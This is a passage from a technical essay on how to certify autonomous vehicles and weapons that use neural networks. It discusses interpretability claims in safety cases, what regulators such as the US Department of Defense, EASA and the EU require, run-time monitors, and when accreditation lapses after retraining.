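- The method is right. It provides the kind of explanation that the claim promises, and the explanation is faithful to what the model really does.
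- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time, in the place where they need it.
- The format is right. Those people can understand it.

A certifier needs evidence before approving a system, which affects the choice of method. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while an autonomous vehicle may need to provide one only after an incident. Neither kind of explanation shows a certifier how the system will behave in future. Ward suggests in *Interpretability requirements* that where an accident is impermissible, a project may prioritise transparency that lets people predict future behaviour.

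Verification has to support the faithfulness part of the pattern. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations with high fidelity can mislead because they do not capture causes, several quite different explanations may fit equally well, and small changes in the input can alter them a lot. A fidelity score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Interchange interventions and tests that separate rival models address the first two problems directly, though most methods for applying them to neural networks are newer than the pattern.

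Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map, although neither network is interpretable by itself. Ward and Habli consider the explanation faithful by definition, because clinicians see the system's real structure. The explanation is faithful about the route the information takes, but it does not show which features of the map the second network uses. As with concept bottlenecks, the map might also carry information that its labels do not suggest. A certifier who wanted to predict the system's diagnoses would still have to test both networks.

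An interpretability claim is useful in a safety case only if another part of the case depends on it. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites the principle that developers who make interpretability a safety requirement must link it clearly to a safety outcome. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety.

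This invented argument makes that link for the car that responds to the rise. The developer wants permission to run the car on a set of kerbed roads.

1. Top claim: in dry daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car will not drive off the approved roads. Steps 2 to 5 support this claim.
2. The car turns away wherever the ground rises by at least 10 cm. Evidence: paired recordings, interventions on the network's internal values, and live tests.
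3. Every edge of the approved roads has such a rise. Evidence: a laser survey.
4. **Weakest step:** nothing else on these roads stops the car from responding to the rise. Evidence: a screening experiment on twenty factors, and 3,000 live approaches to randomly chosen edges without a failure.
5. The cars in service have the same network and sensors as the car in the tests. Evidence: a digital fingerprint of the weights, and inspections.

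Step 4 is the weakest because it covers everything the team did not think of. The screening experiment tested only the listed factors. Leaves piled against a kerb might hide the rise, or a worn line might matter after all. The 3,000 successes show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails at fewer than about one edge in a thousand. If a car approaches 100 edges a day, that still allows about one failure every ten days.

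The decision model is useful in step 3 because, if it is right, the developer can add a road by surveying its kerbs instead of driving thousands of approaches there. Responding to the rise needs to find the edge of a road only where every edge has a kerb, because step 3 restricts the car to those places. The argument doesn't depend on the method working on roads in general.

Ward and Habli recommend writing such a case in phases, with a preliminary version while developers collect the data, interim versions during training and verification, and an operational version for deployment. An early version of this case would have shown that the training data contained no cliffs when developers could still easily add some.

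### What authorities ask for

US defence policy mainly requires evidence of how a system behaves. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Its testing rules, which the Department of Defense reproduces in the guidebook, require rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, realistic developmental and operational tests, and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Systems with AI must also be shown to be robust against their design requirements. These rules do not mention explaining what causes the system's decisions.

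The guidebook is advisory. It describes a vision component that might trigger a stop command whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. That description is a small decision model, and a tester could check it in an afternoon with some red objects. Yet the ten methods the guidebook lists for black-box components do not include establishing such a model and trying to refute it. The closest is cognitive instrumentation, which records a system's internal states. The list also includes assurance cases.

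A 2023 international declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed when the guidebook appeared, calls for auditable development methods and data sources. It also calls for those who use or approve a system to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to judge when to use it. A decision model could provide some of that understanding, though a good table of test results could too.

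Valentin and colleagues explain that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires engineers to trace and review how software works as well as test it, because testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Engineers cannot trace and review a neural network in the usual way, because its behaviour comes from training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore published guidance on "learning assurance", which covers the development and monitoring of machine-learning systems. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

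According to Valentin and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for the system to monitor its inputs, outputs and internal "situation representation" in operation. They take "situation representation" to include a network's activations, so they built a monitor for them. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the phrase fits a readable list of nearby aircraft and runways at least as well. On either interpretation, the guidance calls for internal evidence, but none of the three monitoring targets is a tested causal account of the system's decisions.

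The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which sets out principles and plans rather than detailed requirements. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that focuses on the process developers use to build and approve AI systems.

For road vehicles, the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for approving fully automated driving systems. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues reviewed it in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, written for a French project on automated transport that ran from 2021 to 2024. They found that none of its twelve groups of performance requirements, which cover areas such as normal traffic, critical situations, failures and cyber security, refers to a possible AI component. A car would therefore face the same requirements whether its developers wrote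 its driving rules by hand or trained a network. Under the regulation's framework for judging the credibility of simulations, a developer who relies on a model of the car's surroundings must validate it, but the regulation does not require a validated model of the car's decisions.

The test method that UN working groups developed for automated driving also combines several kinds of behavioural evidence. Régnier and colleagues list virtual tests, track tests, real-road tests, an audit, and monitoring in service. A decision model fits most naturally in the audit, because auditors examine how a developer knows the vehicle is safe.

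Two industry standards give developers more freedom. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product without prescribing a technology or a pass mark for road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also requires an assurance argument. Under either standard, a developer may use a decision model as evidence, and an assessor may ask whether the argument is sound without it.

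| Document | Main evidence | Explanation or internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, verification and validation | Not in its testing rules |
| 2025 guidebook | Tests and an assurance case, as advice | Recommends recording internal states |
| EASA guidance | Control of the learning process, tests, monitoring | Yes, including the situation representation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Scenarios, tests, audit, reports from service | Nothing specific to AI |
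| UL 4600 | A safety case | The developer chooses what the case needs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI | The developer chooses what the argument needs |

None of these documents requires a validated causal model of the system's decisions, so a developer who offers one has to persuade the authority that it can replace or reduce some other evidence.

### The case for doing without a decision model

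There are good reasons not to require a causal model for certification. Examiners license human drivers after watching them drive, and regulators approve some drugs before anyone fully understands how they work. If a system performs well in a representative sample of situations, operates only in the conditions that sample covers, and has an independent monitor to stop it when it goes wrong, an explanation of its network may add little to the evidence that it is safe.

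*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this approach modelled on the staged approval of drugs. The authority approves specific uses in specific contexts, and revises these approvals as evidence arrives. Testing begins in the laboratory, then moves to real environments under close control, where testers look for contexts in which the system fails, and finally to supervised service. A system can also move back a stage.

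Their example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone loses its connection on 2% of city flights and 0.1% of suburban ones, and that a forced landing hits the robot one time in a hundred. The risk per flight is then

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 in the city

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 in the suburbs

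An authority with a limit of 0.0001 could approve the suburbs and refuse the city without knowing how the drone's network recognises anything. The designers could also change the rule so that the drone lands only on roofs in the city. Bakirtzis and colleagues do use a model here, but it describes movements, connections and hazards, and they assume that the low-level controller works.

Run-time monitors further reduce the need for explanation. The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous software that can take over and bring the machine to a safe state. It works with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements. For the car at the cliff, a monitor could compare the car's position with a surveyed map and brake when the car comes within two metres of any edge. It would stop the car whether the network responds to kerbs, paint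 or something nobody has identified.

The best evidence for this position comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, according to a 2025 study. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but the difference is so large that it is hard to dismiss. The comparison uses crash counts and needs no causal account of how the taxis' networks make decisions.

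A good average result does not settle what happens in rare conditions. In the United States, human drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car does better, a developer needs about 240 million miles without a death, and has to start again after any change that might affect the rate. Aviation's targets are much harder to demonstrate this way. Valentin and colleagues give the limit for large passenger aircraft as one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate by experience alone. The world's airlines make about forty million flights a year, so even if every flight lasted two hours and carried the same system, this would take nearly forty years. Valentin and colleagues attribute aviation's safety record to engineers who specified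 and understood every step of each component, so that record does not show that behavioural evidence alone is enough.

Changed conditions are a second problem. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for fully marked US roads that later has to drive on unmarked roads, or in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. The old record is accurate, but nobody knows how much of it still applies. A decision model can help determine this by showing, for example, that the vehicle follows painted lines, in which case the record does not apply to unmarked roads.

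According to the guidebook, a monitor itself needs verification and validation, and defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A monitor is easiest to trust when reliable sensors can measure the hazard directly, as with altitude or distance to a surveyed edge. A monitor that has to detect pedestrians probably needs its own neural network, which would raise the same validation problem as the system it monitors.

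Suppose a car's network misses one road edge in 1,000 and its monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss one edge in 100,000. But if both learned to detect edges by the rise in the ground, both fail at every cliff, and the joint rate may be as high as one in 1,000. To argue that the monitor is independent, the developer has to know something about what each responds to. A partial decision model would be enough if it showed that the monitor does not depend on the same cue as the network.

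Behavioural evidence, combined with operating limits and runtime monitors, seems sufficient where conditions are stable, failures are frequent enough to count, and simple sensors can detect the hazard. Developers who want to extend approval to places with little test data, or to claim a failure rate too low to measure, need another basis for those claims. A causal model of the system's decisions could provide one, but nobody has yet shown that such a model is reliable enough for this in a car or an aircraft.

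### Access to the system

A team cannot obtain or check much of a decision model without the developer's cooperation. The programmes that Porter and colleagues dealt with refused to share information about their decision software or let testers attach instruments.

Porter and colleagues recommend that the Department obtain rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data that systems produce. They consider this essential, though they expect resistance because sharing is against developers' interests, and they acknowledge that the Department has historically failed to get such rights.

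What a team can do depends on the kind of access it has:

| Access | What the team can check |
|---|---|
| The machine only | Predictions about behaviour in staged situations |
| Inputs and outputs of the network | Paired recordings, screening experiments, surrogates |
| Activations, read only | Probes and dictionaries, which suggest factors but do not show their use |
| Activations, with permission to change them | Patching, interchange interventions, causal scrubbing |
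| Weights and training data | All of these, plus formal proofs and a search for confounded factors |

The second row would already be enough to expose the car that responds to kerbs. A developer who will not reveal the weights could offer a sealed copy of the network that accepts the tester's images and returns its decisions. For the internal checks, the developer could run the tester's procedure on inputs kept secret until the day of the test. This would give the developer less opportunity to choose favourable recordings, and the tester would not need a copy of the algorithm. The tester would still have to trust that the tested network is the one in the vehicle.

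According to the guidebook, designers have to build in the means of testing an autonomous system, so test experts need to take part when the Department writes the requirements. For traditional systems, they have often had little part in this. A programme that seeks access to the activations after the contract is signed may have to pay for it separately, and the developer may refuse.

Sometimes even the developer lacks access. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on proprietary language models that another company maintains. That company may update the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version that an authority approved. A vehicle or robot whose planner calls such a model over a network would have the same problem, and its decision model could suddenly become obsolete. The owner would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version, or a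 copy of the language model that runs on board.

### When accreditation lapses

Accreditation applies to a particular network, set of conditions and use, and it lapses when any of these changes. Retraining is the clearest example, because the new network may respond to different information even if it has the same structure and better test scores. This can happen because training does not give any weight a fixed meaning.

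When software changes after the first round of operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires developers to test it to confirm that its critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools where feasible, and to identify any new operating states. Testers then characterise the system's behaviour in each new state, as directed by the Department's head of operational testing. A change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

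These rules suit software with a written list of states, such as "cruise", "turn" and "stop". A retrained network can keep the same states but move between them for different reasons. If the car begins to follow the painted line instead of the kerb, it still cruises, turns and stops, and it still passes the regression tests on roads that have both. To detect this change, a team has to include the tests that originally distinguished between the rival decision models.

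Changes to other parts of the car can also invalidate the model. A new camera may sit lower or produce sharper images, and a new planner may react later to the same perceived kerb. A decision model that covers only perception stays valid when the planner changes, but a model of the whole car's behaviour needs to be checked again.

Some systems may keep learning in service. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. This may be useful in a forest but would seriously handicap the vehicle in a desert, and observers might hardly notice the change. Such a system can also drift from the required performance, or lose its training for rare but important situations because it meets only common ones. Test results then describe the system only as it was when tested.

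If a system's weights change every day, its decision model cannot be re-accredited fast enough to stay valid. The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights in service, collect data, retrain at intervals, and accredit the model again before each release. If a system must adapt in the field, the authority could limit learning to a small part of it, such as a correction for tyre wear, and accredit the model only for decisions that do not depend on that part. A monitor that never learns could enforce the remaining limits.

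New conditions can end an accreditation even if the machine stays the same. Operators often find new uses for equipment, as US forces did when they began to attack moving vehicles with a laser-guided bomb designed for use against buildings. The environment can change too. If a town removes its kerbs to help wheelchair users, Model 2 still describes the car correctly and can keep its accreditation. But step 3 of the safety argument is now false, so the permission that relied on the model ends and the roads must close to the car.

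### Comparing network versions

Repeating the whole analysis after every update would take a lot of work. Sun and Toneva's test, which compares two networks using altered variants of each, might show whether a new version still works like the old one. It measures how easily a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's, and counts the networks as close if the conversion is easy.

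In each of n rounds, the algorithm asks whether the old network is at least as close to its own variant as to the new network, and asks the same about the new network. Let s be the total number of times the answer is yes. The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks use the same mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. With two questions in each of n rounds, s is then about n and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0. For example, with 100 rounds, s = 110 gives a score of 0.90 and s = 190 gives 0.10.

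A team would have to calibrate the score before using it to justify skipping tests. Sun and Toneva found that some pairs of language models from different families scored higher than expected, and could not explain why. A safety team would worry most about scores that are too high, because they could lead it to skip tests it needs. To calibrate the score, the team could retrain the network several times, making some versions rely on paint and others on kerbs, and compare the scores of pairs known to match with those of pairs known to differ.

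The result also depends on which recordings the team uses. If they all show kerbed roads with painted lines, two networks that follow different cues may have very similar activations. The comparison needs recordings in which only one of these cues is present, or in which the kerb and the lines follow different paths.

A quicker first check is to rerun the old predictions. If the decision model refers only to things in the scene, such as the height of a kerb, the team can put the same paired recordings through the new network without any new analysis. It can also test the old mapping to internal units with a few hundred interchange interventions. A high score on swaps that should change the decision is good evidence that the network still uses the same mechanism. A low score is ambiguous, because the same variable may now be encoded in other units, and the team would then have to search for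 it again.

What a team must repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Tests that separate the rival models, verification against the new weights, and a fresh random sample of live tests |
| New sensor | Paired recordings from the new sensor, then live tests |
| New planner, same perception network | Tests of the connection between them and of the whole vehicle; the model of perception can stand |
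| Learning in service | All the checks for a retrained network, at fixed intervals and before any extension of use |
| New area or task | Validation in the new conditions, with a new search for confounded factors |
| New use of the decision model | A new judgement of which errors matter, and more tests if the old ones were too coarse |

Old live tests are still useful as a list of situations to try again. If the new network fails a test that the old one passed, the team should suspend the accreditation until it knows why, even if the average score has improved.
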